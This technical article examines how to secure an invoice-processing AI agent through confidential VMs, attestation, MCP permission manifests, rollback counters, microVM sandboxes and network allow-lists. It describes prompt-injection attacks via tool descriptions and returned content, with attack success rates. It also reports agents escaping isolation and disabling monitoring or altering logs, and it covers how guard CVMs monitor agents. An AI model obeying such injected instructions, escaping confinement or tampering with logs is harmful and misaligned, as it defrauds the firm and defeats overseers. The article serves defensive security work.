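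The team used language models to draft the manifests from each server's code. It sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers and reports that 80.9% were correct, but that figure is based on only about 21 verdicts (17 acceptances and 4 rejections) because 74% of the developers never replied. In a more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the drafts matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which would stop a plug-in from working properly but would not help an attacker. The other six granted excess permissions.

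The team then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped parts of the last one, which combined several attacks. The fake Google Maps server failed because its container could contact only Google's address. In a separate test, a server written to steal an SSH key succeeded without AgentBound. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it, and with full restrictions it could not read the key.

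The attacks that got through stayed within the permissions or targeted only the model. One server was supposed to tell the time, but its description contained an instruction for the model to redirect another tool's cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address. The time server accessed nothing forbidden, and the transfer tool was allowed to make transfers. A similar plug-in could include an instruction for the invoice agent to use a different bank account, so the firm would still need a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

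AgentBound added 100 to 300 milliseconds to the startup time of most servers tested and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation. An agent usually starts a plug-in once and uses it many times, so these delays are no reason to omit the restrictions.

For the four servers from the first collection, including the false Google Maps server, the manifests came from the original, harmless versions, so the tests resemble a trusted plug-in that turns malicious after an update, as LiteLLM did. Someone who writes a plug-in to be malicious from the start can request broad permissions and hope that the user agrees. AgentBound also downloads each server's package before it closes the network, so a malicious installation script might run while the connection is still open. In a CVM, the startup measurement would not cover the downloaded code either. The service author should instead include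 the plug-ins and their manifests in the measured image, which would also prevent the operator from loosening the permissions.

AgentBound relies on Docker, a common container program, and on the Linux kernel, so malware that exploits a flaw in either can escape its container. AgentBound restricts only MCP servers. A package such as LiteLLM runs inside the harness, outside these containers, and would keep the harness's full access. A firewall outside the CVM could block connections to any server other than the firm's mail server, database and bank. Malware in the CVM could not switch the firewall off, but with the mailbox password it could still email the data out.

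### The build environment as a target

An attacker who controls the computer that builds the image can insert malicious code without compromising any of the agent's packages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", because code inserted there runs where the secrets are readable. The attacker can get in through compilers, container builders or other tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that developers were downloading enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them.

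The March attack on LiteLLM also began with a build tool, Trivy. The company used Trivy in its security checks but did not include it in the finished library, so a customer who reviewed all of LiteLLM's dependencies would have missed it. The service author should protect the build server as carefully as the CVM, give its tools as few credentials as possible, and keep the credentials for publishing a release away from routine scans.

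Protecting the server isn't enough if the other parties don't trust its owner. Besides reproducible builds, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or choosing an image from an independent or open-source project that others have already checked.

A reproducible build is the strongest option for the invoice agent, but it should include the outside packages, because everyone who downloads the same finished copy of LiteLLM will reproduce the malware. Building LiteLLM from the project's public source reveals the three extra files in the October package.

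Provenance records, which list a package's source and build process, can reveal a substitution with less effort. In the October attack, the build records for LiteLLM's container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", according to Help Net Security. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that accepts only the exact name would have rejected the image. Checking the signature would not have helped, because the company's own pipeline had signed the malicious release. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method with no stored key for attackers to steal, but they could still use the pipeline to sign a release, as they did in October.

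The simplest precaution may be to wait a few days before installing new package releases. According to ITmedia, the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security says that no users of its service, which holds back new PyPI packages for three days, suffered harm in October. Both malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared from PyPI within hours, so a three-day delay would have kept them out of the invoice agent. The method works only if somebody else finds the malware within the three days. It also delays urgent security fixes, so the service author would need to review those by hand and let them through early.

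## What is protected when the agent uses outside services, other agents or storage?

The invoice agent has to send data out of its CVM to do its job. It logs in to the mail server, queries the accounts database, orders payments from the bank and writes its records to a disk. Encryption protects the data on the way, but the recipient decrypts it. Forough and colleagues explain that confidential computing protects data only while it remains inside an attested boundary. Once data leaves that boundary, the firm depends on the recipient and on ordinary access control.

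### Three common deployments

The table shows who can read what, assuming that the hardware isolation is not broken and the software inside each TEE is not malicious. "Results" means the model's answers and whatever the tools return.

| Deployment | Prompt | Credentials | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and model both inside TEEs | The harness and the model's software | The harness; each outside service also sees the password or token it receives | The harness and any service it forwards them to |
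| Harness inside a TEE, model behind a commercial interface | The harness and the model provider | As above; the provider also sees any secret that ends up in a prompt | The harness and the model provider |
| Several agents in separate TEEs | Each agent sees what the others send it | Each agent sees its own, plus any that another agent hands over | Every agent that passes them on |

The invoice agent has so far used the arrangement in the top row, which can still leak data in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, if the harness keeps old emails in a hosted vector database, which searches stored text by meaning, the database service can read them unless it also runs in a TEE. The service author could avoid this by running the database inside the agent's own CVM.

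### A model behind a commercial interface

Many of the strongest models are available only through their developers' interfaces, so the service author may rent one. The harness stays in the CVM and sends each prompt over an encrypted connection. The provider's server has to decrypt the prompt to run the model, so the provider can read everything the agent sends, including the author's instructions, the supplier's email and the agent's notes. Because agents resend their history at every step, the provider gradually receives most of what the agent reads.

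Attesting the harness doesn't help, because the attestation covers only the firm's side of the connection. The CVM still keeps the cloud operator away from the payment key and the stored records. But if one company supplies both the cloud and the model, the harness sends that company much of the data that the CVM stops it from reading in memory.

The model provider also chooses the agent's next step. A dishonest employee or an intruder there could return an instruction to pay a different account. The harness should therefore treat the model's answers as untrusted, as it would after a prompt injection, and let a policy checker decide which payments may go out.

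The firm could reduce what the provider sees by having the harness replace account numbers and names with placeholders, then restore the real values before it calls a tool. This works for bank details, which the model does not need to read, but not for the goods and prices it has to compare with past orders. The provider might also promise in a contract to delete the prompts, though the firm cannot check that promise through attestation.

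A stronger solution is for the provider to run the model in its own TEE and let the harness check the attestation before sending anything, much as the WhatsApp app does with Meta's servers. The encrypted connection must end inside the TEE. If it ends at an ordinary server that distributes the requests, the provider can read the prompts there.

### What attesting a remote tool server adds

An agent often reaches its tools through MCP servers on other machines. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places a local server inside the agent application's trust boundary, whereas a remote one is a network service with its own access controls. Suppose the invoice agent uses a remote server to look up suppliers' bank details in a company register. The firm wants correct answers, and it wants its queries to stay private because together they reveal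 who its suppliers are.

Attestation can help with privacy. If the tool server runs in a CVM, the harness can check its measurement the same way the firm's key server checks the agent's. If the measurement matches, the firm knows which program will receive the queries. If someone the firm trusts has reviewed that program and found that it stores nothing, the people who run the server have no easy way to collect the list.

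*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each MCP server publish an attestation document at a fixed web address, which the agent's software verifies before using the server. Public servers do not currently publish one, so the proposal also lets the agent's side sign a statement about the server instead. The firm then relies on its own judgement of the server.

Attestation does not make the answers correct. If a fraudster has entered a false account number in the register, the attested program will return it. Forough and colleagues note that an attested tool can also return harmful instructions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that this is dangerous because the model reads a server's tool descriptions and contents as trusted context before it decides what to send to a tool.

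### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, identify three weaknesses in MCP itself:

- A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody verifies them.
- A server can ask the agent's model to complete a text, a feature called sampling. The model cannot distinguish this request from one by the user.
- The model sees the output of all servers together, so one server can influence how the agent uses another. For example, a malicious currency converter could tell the invoice agent to fetch the supplier list and include it in the next conversion request.

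The AttestMCP extension requires each server to present a certificate that lists its permitted capabilities. Every message carries a code that authenticates the sender, and sampling requests carry a label with the server's name. Data can move from one server to another only if the user agrees.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers and three models. For comparison, they connected the same tools to the models without MCP.

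| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the certificate was cached. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) all date from 2024, so the comparison between columns is more informative than the rates themselves.

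The 8.7% success rate for attacks that spread between servers looks too low. In a separate test, these attacks still succeeded 31.7% of the time when the user was asked before data moved between servers. The rate fell to 8.7% only when such movement was forbidden altogether, which cut the share of completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, so it is unclear how it matched the stricter setting. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read each request carefully.

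AttestMCP relies on certificates from platform vendors, who check that the applicant controls a web domain or a package account. Despite its name, it does not use hardware attestation, though Forough and colleagues classify it as TEE-backed. A certificate shows who is responsible for a server and what the server may do, but not what code it is running. An intruder who took over a certified server could keep using its certificate until the vendor revoked it. If the server ran in a TEE, checking its measurement as well would reveal that its code had been altered.

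Most of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in legitimately retrieved content. According to Maloyan and Namiot, no protocol change can solve this, and a server with valid credentials can still send malicious content.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Suppose the bookkeeper gives instructions to a finance assistant, which passes payment tasks to the invoice agent. Before paying, the invoice agent asks the supplier's order agent whether the goods have left the warehouse. Each agent runs in its own CVM, and the supplier's agent is in another company's cloud.

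The assistant attests the invoice agent, and the invoice agent attests the order agent. The assistant then has evidence of what code the invoice agent runs, but none about the order agent. If the invoice agent's measured image contains both a rule to reject unapproved agents and the list of approved ones, the assistant can conclude only that the order agent was on the list. If the harness loads the list after starting, the measurement may not cover the list, and the assistant cannot conclude even that.

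To know what code answered, the assistant needs the order agent's own attestation report, and the invoice agent has to forward it. The report must also belong to this particular answer, because a faulty or compromised invoice agent could otherwise attach a genuine old report to an answer it had invented. The order agent can prevent this by having the hardware sign a report that includes the hash

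H(assistant's random number, question, answer)

The assistant recomputes the hash from the forwarded question and answer, then checks the signature and the measurement. In a chain of five agents, the first would need four such reports and current reference values for four programs, possibly from four different companies.

The task is easier if all the agents run in one CVM, as in Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues. Omega combines the measurements of the model, adapters, tools and other agents into a single attested identity. But Forough and colleagues judge that it does not fully solve the problem for long chains.

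Even a complete set of reports cannot show that the agents did what the user wanted. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to pay the paper supplier's bills except the disputed one from March. The assistant shortens this to "pay the paper supplier's open bills", and the invoice agent pays the disputed bill too. Every agent ran approved code, and nobody attacked the system. Forough and colleagues write that no standard mechanism can currently prove that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

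To avoid relying on the agents' wording, the firm could have the bookkeeper sign a form that lists the supplier, the invoice numbers, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The agents would pass the form along unchanged, and a policy checker would compare each payment with it. This works for payments because the important limits fit into fixed fields, but it would be much harder for an instruction such as "negotiate a fair price".

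The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating tasks between agents, provides only part of this. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0.0 lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. The request travels back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But by design, the standard does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so the companies involved have to agree on this themselves.

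### CAEC: shared memory between agents

Two CVMs on the same machine normally exchange data through memory that the host can read, so they must encrypt every message. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) modifies the firmware of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to let CVMs share a memory region that neither the hypervisor nor any other CVM can access.

The firmware gives each CVM a unique identifier and includes it in the attestation report. Each owner checks the other CVM's report and passes the verified identifier to its own CVM. One CVM then creates the region, names the other CVM and decides whether that CVM may write or only read. The firmware connects them only after the second CVM names the first in return. The creator can withdraw access at any time.

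Every CVM needs a new identifier. Arm's firmware normally distinguishes CVMs by a memory address that the hypervisor supplies. A malicious hypervisor could shut down the supplier's attested agent and start its own program at the same address, and the invoice agent would then share its data with that program.

In prototype tests, communication through CAEC took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypted messages. Sharing one copy of a language model between two CVMs cut the system's memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%. The changes made the firmware about 6% larger. Abdollahi and colleagues say the same approach may be impossible on AMD's SEV-SNP without new hardware.

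CAEC prevents the host from accessing the memory that agents on one machine use to communicate. It doesn't protect against side channels or physical attacks, and the agents still have to check what they receive. If a supplier's agent writes a false delivery date into the shared memory, the firmware will keep the operator from accessing it but won't check whether the date is correct.

### BlockA2A: a record of who sent what

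*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers agents from different organisations that share no central authority. Each agent gets a decentralised identifier, a name linked to a public signing key. A blockchain holds a hash of the agent's identity document and records whether the document has been revoked. The supplier's agent signs each message it sends. The invoice agent uses the blockchain to verify the sender's identity document, then checks the signature and whether the sender may make this request.

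The blockchain also stores hashes of tasks, and the agents involved jointly sign each milestone. If the supplier later denied confirming a delivery, the firm could show the signed record. Programs on the blockchain enforce access rules and can withdraw an agent's permissions.

In BlockA2A, creating a signature took 0.2 milliseconds, checking one took 13, and recording a milestone took 64. Zou and colleagues measured these times on a single server with a local test blockchain, so a real network would add delay. They argue case by case that BlockA2A resists attacks, but do not report how many it stopped. To counter prompt injection, the system compares the text an agent receives with a hash on the blockchain. This catches changes made in transit, but not malicious text that the sender itself wrote and registered.

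A BlockA2A signature proves that somebody used a particular key, while an attestation proves what code is running. If the supplier's key server released the signing key only to an attested CVM, the signature would also be evidence that approved code had sent the message.

The blockchain may not be necessary. *InterSAGE* (2026), a successor system from the same designers, replaces it with general-purpose cryptography. With or without a blockchain, the more basic question of whom to trust remains. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) concludes that agents still have to trust the organisations that issue their credentials, and that how to identify trustworthy ones is unresolved. The firm can settle this by contract with a regular supplier, but not with an agent it has never met.

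### Restoring yesterday's disk

The invoice agent keeps its records on an encrypted disk that belongs to the operator. The operator cannot read or forge a record, but it can copy the whole disk and put the old copy back later, which is called a rollback attack. SEV-SNP prevents a hypervisor from rolling back the memory of a running CVM, but it does not prevent rollback of the disk.

1. On Monday evening, the operator copies the disk. The agent's records list the paper supplier's invoice for €4,800 as unpaid.
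2. On Tuesday, the agent pays the invoice and marks it as paid.
3. On Tuesday night, the operator shuts down the CVM, restores Monday's copy and starts the CVM again.
4. The CVM passes attestation, because the measurement covers the software and not the records. The firm's key server releases the disk key and the payment key.
5. The old disk decrypts without an error, because the agent itself wrote everything on it.
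6. The agent finds an unpaid invoice and pays it. The supplier has now received €9,600.

A dishonest supplier could bribe an administrator to do this. The same method could restore a supplier the firm had removed from the approved list, or a poisoned note it had deleted. *SvTPM* (2019) describes an attack on a virtual security chip that locks after too many wrong passwords. The attacker restores an earlier snapshot, which resets the count of failed attempts, and keeps guessing.

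The firm may have a legitimate reason to restore an old disk, such as undoing a faulty update. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that defences that never let a system return to an earlier state also block this kind of recovery. Their system, Rebound, allows a rollback if a policy authorises it, and records it in a log that reveals tampering. After an authorised rollback, the firm would still have to compare the agent's records with the bank's before letting the agent make any payments.

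### Counters and replicas

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. The agent stores a version number v with its records and raises the counter c each time it saves. When it starts, it accepts the disk only if

v = c

If both numbers were 41 on Monday and 42 after Tuesday's payment, Monday's disk would fail the check because its number would still be 41. The operator must not be able to reset the counter, and CVMs have no such counter built in. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), CVMs need a trusted outside party to provide one, such as an SGX enclave on the same machine or a remote service. The firm's own key server could be that party.

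A crash between the two updates can make the check give the wrong result. If the agent raises the counter before it writes to the disk, a crash leaves version 41 on the disk and 42 in the counter, and the agent rejects its own valid records. If it writes to the disk first, a crash leaves the counter at 41, so the operator can present Monday's copy and pass the check.

CVM-Store groups changes into epochs and registers each epoch with the trusted party, which leaves a small window in which the host can undo changes that are not yet registered. In the safer mode, new changes wait until the current epoch is registered, so a crash loses at most one epoch. A faster mode does not wait, so a crash can lose two.

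For the invoice agent, even one lost epoch could contain a payment. The harness should therefore record that it is about to pay, wait until the counter covers that record, and only then contact the bank. If the operator restarts the CVM, the agent finds the record and asks the bank whether the payment went through.

Cloud companies also move running virtual machines between servers, but a counter built into the old server stays behind. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) solves this by transferring the old value and adding it to the new server's counter, which starts at zero. If the new server does not load the value correctly, the program stops.

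A counter can detect an old disk but cannot restore the missing records. *Rollbaccine* (2025) replicates disk writes to other machines, so that an unmodified application can recover as if the attack had not happened. The application has to wait until writes it marks as permanent reach the other machines, which slows it down, but the rest can be copied in the background. The firm should keep at least one replica with a different operator, because a single operator might be able to roll back all the copies together.

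Payment numbers that the bank accepts only once also prevent a double payment, but only if the harness derives each number from the supplier and the invoice. If the harness picks a random number and stores it on the disk, the rollback erases the number, the harness picks a new one, and the bank accepts the second payment. Payment numbers do not protect the agent's notes or its list of approved suppliers, so the firm needs a counter for those or must keep them in its own database.

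## Does it protect the host and outsiders from the agent?

Suppose a supplier sends its prices in an unusual file format, and the invoice agent writes a short Python program to convert them. The operator's server then runs code that no person wrote or read. If that code is harmful, the agent is the attacker, and the operator needs to protect the host, the other customers on it and any outside computer the code can reach.

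An agent might run harmful code because an injection misled it, because it installed a malicious package, or because the model chose a destructive way to finish an ordinary task. In *Airlock*, a design for confining agents, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) argue that training and filters only make such behaviour less likely, so the operator should treat the agent as potentially malicious. They cite recent incidents in which agents being trained or tested at AI laboratories, including OpenAI, escaped their isolation and reached outside systems, and in which some agents disabled monitoring or altered logs.

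### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A program opens files and sends packets by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a Linux container, the agent's code makes these calls directly to the host's kernel, so an exploitable bug there can give it control of the whole server. The operator can block risky calls, but ordinary software needs many different calls to work. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation.

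gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process and answers the system calls itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it passes no call straight through and makes only a small set of host calls of its own. The drawback is that gVisor has to reimplement every feature a program uses. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a rival tool, notes that this costs speed and compatibility, particularly for software build tools.

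A microVM gives the agent's code its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualization features restrict this guest kernel to the memory the host assigned to it. When the guest tries to do something privileged, such as contacting a device, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which on Linux is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. For most devices, KVM passes the request to a virtual machine monitor, a program that imitates hardware. If the agent's code takes over the guest kernel, it still controls only the guest.

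Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for microVMs, leaves out most features of a general-purpose monitor. It emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the usual monitor for larger virtual machines, supports more than 40 devices. When Agache and colleagues compared the two, QEMU had about 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker had 50,000. Firecracker also gives the guest raw disk blocks instead of files, so the complicated file-system code runs in the guest. Before the guest boots, a program called the jailer confines Firecracker itself to a nearly empty directory and a short list of system calls.

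| Sandbox | What the agent's code talks to | What it has to exploit to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, except for blocked calls | A bug in that kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel in an ordinary process | A bug in the substitute, then one in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own Linux kernel on imitated hardware | A bug in KVM, or one in the monitor followed by an escape from its jail |

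A Firecracker microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. Amazon uses Firecracker to run different customers' programs on the same servers, and so do the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox, according to *SideKernel* (2026). *Sandlock* argues that setting up a microVM is excessive for a 50-millisecond Python call. That objection is reasonable for a developer who starts thousands of such calls on a laptop. For an operator who runs strangers' code next to other customers' data, an escape would do much more harm, so the extra eighth of a second is worth accepting.

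MicroVMs are not escape-proof. Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have exploited misconfigurations and software bugs to get out of virtual machines as well as containers. gVisor's developers cite a flaw that left a hypervisor as vulnerable as ordinary operating systems, and they warn against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer. They have a competing design to defend, but the warning is sound because the risk depends on how much host code the guest can reach. A guest can also try to spy on its neighbours through shared parts of the processor. Amazon switches off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and avoids sharing files between microVMs, but Agache and colleagues say no single layer can stop all such leaks.

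### A microVM and a CVM compared

| Question | MicroVM | CVM |
|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the guest out of the host and other guests? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it keep the host out of the guest's memory? | No | Yes, if the hardware works as specified |
| What can the operator inspect? | Memory, running programs, unencrypted disks, network destinations | Timing, memory-access patterns, disk requests, network destinations |
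| What can a remote party verify? | Nothing about the guest, unless it trusts the operator's word | The measurement of the starting software and the security settings |
| Who can stop the guest? | The operator | The operator |
| Does it limit what the agent sends over a permitted connection? | No | No |

A CVM is still a virtual machine, so the host decides how much memory and processor time it gets and which devices it can use. The processor stops the guest from reaching other memory. Encryption keeps the host out of the guest without giving the guest any access to the host. If the invoice agent's conversion program deletes every file it can find, the damage stays inside the CVM, just as it would in a microVM.

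How well a CVM confines a determined attacker also depends on its monitor. NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential workloads uses QEMU, which may give a hostile guest more emulated hardware to attack than Firecracker does. QEMU can run with many of its devices removed, so an operator should check which ones the guest can reach.

### Limiting the network

If the conversion program has an open internet connection, neither kind of virtual machine would stop it from sending the firm's supplier list to a stranger or attacking another company's website. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide for the security company Sophos, likewise says that a sandboxed agent with internet access can still leak credentials it legitimately holds.

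The limits have to come from outside, where the agent's code cannot change them. *Tracekit Box* is a small company's first version of such a system. As Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes it, each job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card, and every connection goes through a program on the host:

1. The agent asks to connect to a named server.
2. The host's program compares the name with an approved list. If the server is on the list, the program looks up its address and refuses private addresses and those of the cloud's internal services.
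3. A separate signing program decides whether to allow the connection and records its decision.
4. If the server is not on the list, the connection then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Only after that does the host look up and check the address.
5. The host connects. If the request needs a key, the host replaces a placeholder with the real key, and only for the service that the key belongs to.

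The agent cannot hide data in address lookups, because the host makes them all. Changes to the firm's files also come back as a proposal, and the signing program accepts or rejects each file. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which show that the rules work as written but not that they would stop a skilled attacker. It does not yet use Firecracker's jailer. It also trusts the host completely, so a dishonest operator could read the real keys.

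Ghosh states that the system does not check what an approved server receives. If that server fetches pages on request, it can pass the firm's data to others. The invoice agent could still email data out.

McKerchar warns that strict lists can make an agent less useful, because nobody can list in advance every site a web research agent will need, and that each new service adds upkeep. He suggests logging such agents' connections first, then adding alerts for large uploads and newly registered web addresses. The invoice agent needs only the mail server, the accounts database and the bank, so its list would be short and rarely change.

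An operator can enforce the same list on a CVM with an outside firewall, even though it cannot read the encrypted traffic.

### Confidential Containers and three-way distrust

Many companies manage their containers with Kubernetes, which runs them across many servers in small groups called pods. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that puts each pod in its own CVM. The virtual machine protects the host from the pod, and the TEE also protects the pod from the host. According to Red Hat (2026), the customer then doesn't have to trust the host, the hypervisor or the cluster's operators.

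NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains why AI companies want both. Suppose the invoice agent again uses a model with secret weights, but this time on servers that a third company runs. The three parties have no reason to trust each other.

| Who is worried | About what | What Confidential Containers contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The infrastructure provider copies the weights | The weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds, and are readable only inside the CVM |
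| Infrastructure provider | The workload contains malicious code that attacks the host | Each pod has its own virtual machine |
| Data owner (the firm) | The infrastructure provider reads the invoices in use | Memory encryption |
| Data owner (the firm) | The model provider misuses or leaks the invoices | Attestation identifies the software, but somebody still has to review it and limit its connections |

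The last row is the weakest, because a CVM protects a program whether or not it leaks data. Both the firm and the infrastructure provider have an interest in a short list of permitted destinations, which would make it harder for the model provider's software to send the invoices away and would also protect outsiders from an agent that goes wrong.

Some ordinary container practices have to change. Normally the host downloads a container's files and passes them to the guest, which would let the operator read or alter them. In Confidential Containers, the guest downloads and unpacks the files itself (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024, *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*). A fixed policy inside the guest also checks each command from the host. In the version NVIDIA describes, the policy blocks unauthorised use of "kubectl exec", which administrators normally use to run a program inside a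 container when diagnosing a problem.

NVIDIA names several things that the design does not cover:

- Defects in the application itself. A harness that accepts malicious input is no safer than before.
- Settings that Kubernetes supplies. The host can change these unless they arrive as sealed secrets, so the firm should not take the bank's address from an ordinary configuration file.
- Storage that the host attaches. A dishonest host could connect its own disk or withhold the right one.
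- Connections between applications, which have to set up their own encryption.
- Most physical attacks, and availability.

Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum also exclude side channels and attackers who are already inside the TEE. Edgeless Systems' *Contrast security overview* describes similar limits for Contrast, a competing product for parties that distrust one another. NVIDIA's lists do not mention harm that a workload does to outsiders on the internet, so the operator needs network rules for that.

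NVIDIA supports its Confidential Containers architecture only when the customer installs it directly on the physical host and runs every GPU in that host in confidential mode. A firm that rents an ordinary virtual machine therefore cannot add it on its own.

### When the operator cannot look inside

Suppose another company complains that the server running the invoice agent is attacking its website. With a microVM, the operator can copy the guest's memory, find the program responsible and see what it was doing. Agache and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers could use most of their familiar Linux tools to troubleshoot Firecracker guests, though Amazon does not routinely give operators access to the machines that serve customers. With a CVM, the encryption that protects the guest's data from the operator also prevents the operator from searching the memory for misuse, because a copy contains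 only ciphertext.

People who favour inspection can argue that outsiders bear the harm and never agreed to let the customer keep its activity private. Monitoring software inside the guest is a poor substitute for inspection from outside, because a hijacked agent that controls the guest's kernel can switch it off. A customer who intends to attack others might choose a CVM so that the operator cannot find evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies that deploy agents to watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs that support an investigation, and both are harder if nobody outside the guest can see what happens inside it.

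The opposing argument is that hardware cannot distinguish an honest investigator from a thief. If the operator's security team can read the agent's memory, so can a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, and either could steal the payment key. A copy of the memory would also include invoices from suppliers unconnected to the complaint. Inspection also often reveals less than people expect. McKerchar writes that tools that monitor a computer's programs see "execution, not intent", so a destructive command looks normal if the agent has permission to run it.

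Even without access to the CVM's memory, the operator can see how much data the CVM sends and where, block a destination, and shut the machine down while asking the customer for an explanation. This is enough to stop an attack on a website, but not to find out who or what caused it.

For the invoice agent, closed memory is the better choice. The firm has a strong incentive to monitor its own agent, and the agent can reach only three permitted destinations, so it has little opportunity to harm outsiders. An operator who rents CVMs to unknown customers for coding agents with open internet access gives up more by accepting closed memory, and could reasonably demand stricter network rules in return. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an open research problem.

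### Airlock's second CVM

As a compromise, Abdollahi and colleagues propose running the agent and its tools in one CVM and a guard in another, so that neither the host nor the agent controls the monitoring. The guard enforces the rules, holds the credentials and writes the log. A dishonest operator could change the rules if the guard ran on the host, and an agent that took over the guest's kernel could change them if the guard shared its CVM.

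The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture with modified firmware. The firmware lets the agent's CVM share memory only with the guard, so the agent can reach disks and the network only through the guard. When the agent tries to open a connection, the guard checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy. It then sends a record to a ledger outside the machine, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The guard waits for a signed receipt before it opens a secure web connection. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the guard inserts the real ones into approved requests. The guard also checks every file access, but does not wait for the ledger each time.

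An agent that takes over its own CVM cannot alter the rules or the log. If it also takes over the guard, it can alter both from then on, but the entries already in the ledger stay intact. It could hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests before that second takeover.

The team ran 12 agent tasks six times each. On average, a task took 85.7 seconds with the guard and the agent in one CVM, 91.4 with two CVMs, and 95.0 with two CVMs and the ledger. The overall slowdown looks small because calls to the model took up most of that time, but the agent's local work alone took a third longer with two CVMs. The figures are estimates, because the team still had to imitate Arm's architecture on a small development board. Moving the design to Intel or AMD machines would need new mechanisms from those companies, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect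 AMD's SEV-SNP to be harder.

The agent might still signal to a dishonest host, for example through the timing of its requests, because the design reduces such covert channels but doesn't remove them all. The user also writes the policy, so it gives little assurance to an operator who distrusts the user. But the log is tied to the guard's attestation and to the policy in force, so a third party can check both. The operator could require this evidence before granting network access, and so learn the agent's limits without reading its memory.

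The two parties would also have to agree on who may read the log and when. It lists files and destinations, so a reader could use it to estimate how many payments the firm makes. The log would be less help in a case of fraud, because the design does not cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to reach. If a poisoned invoice led the agent to pay a thief, the log would show an approved connection to the firm's own bank.
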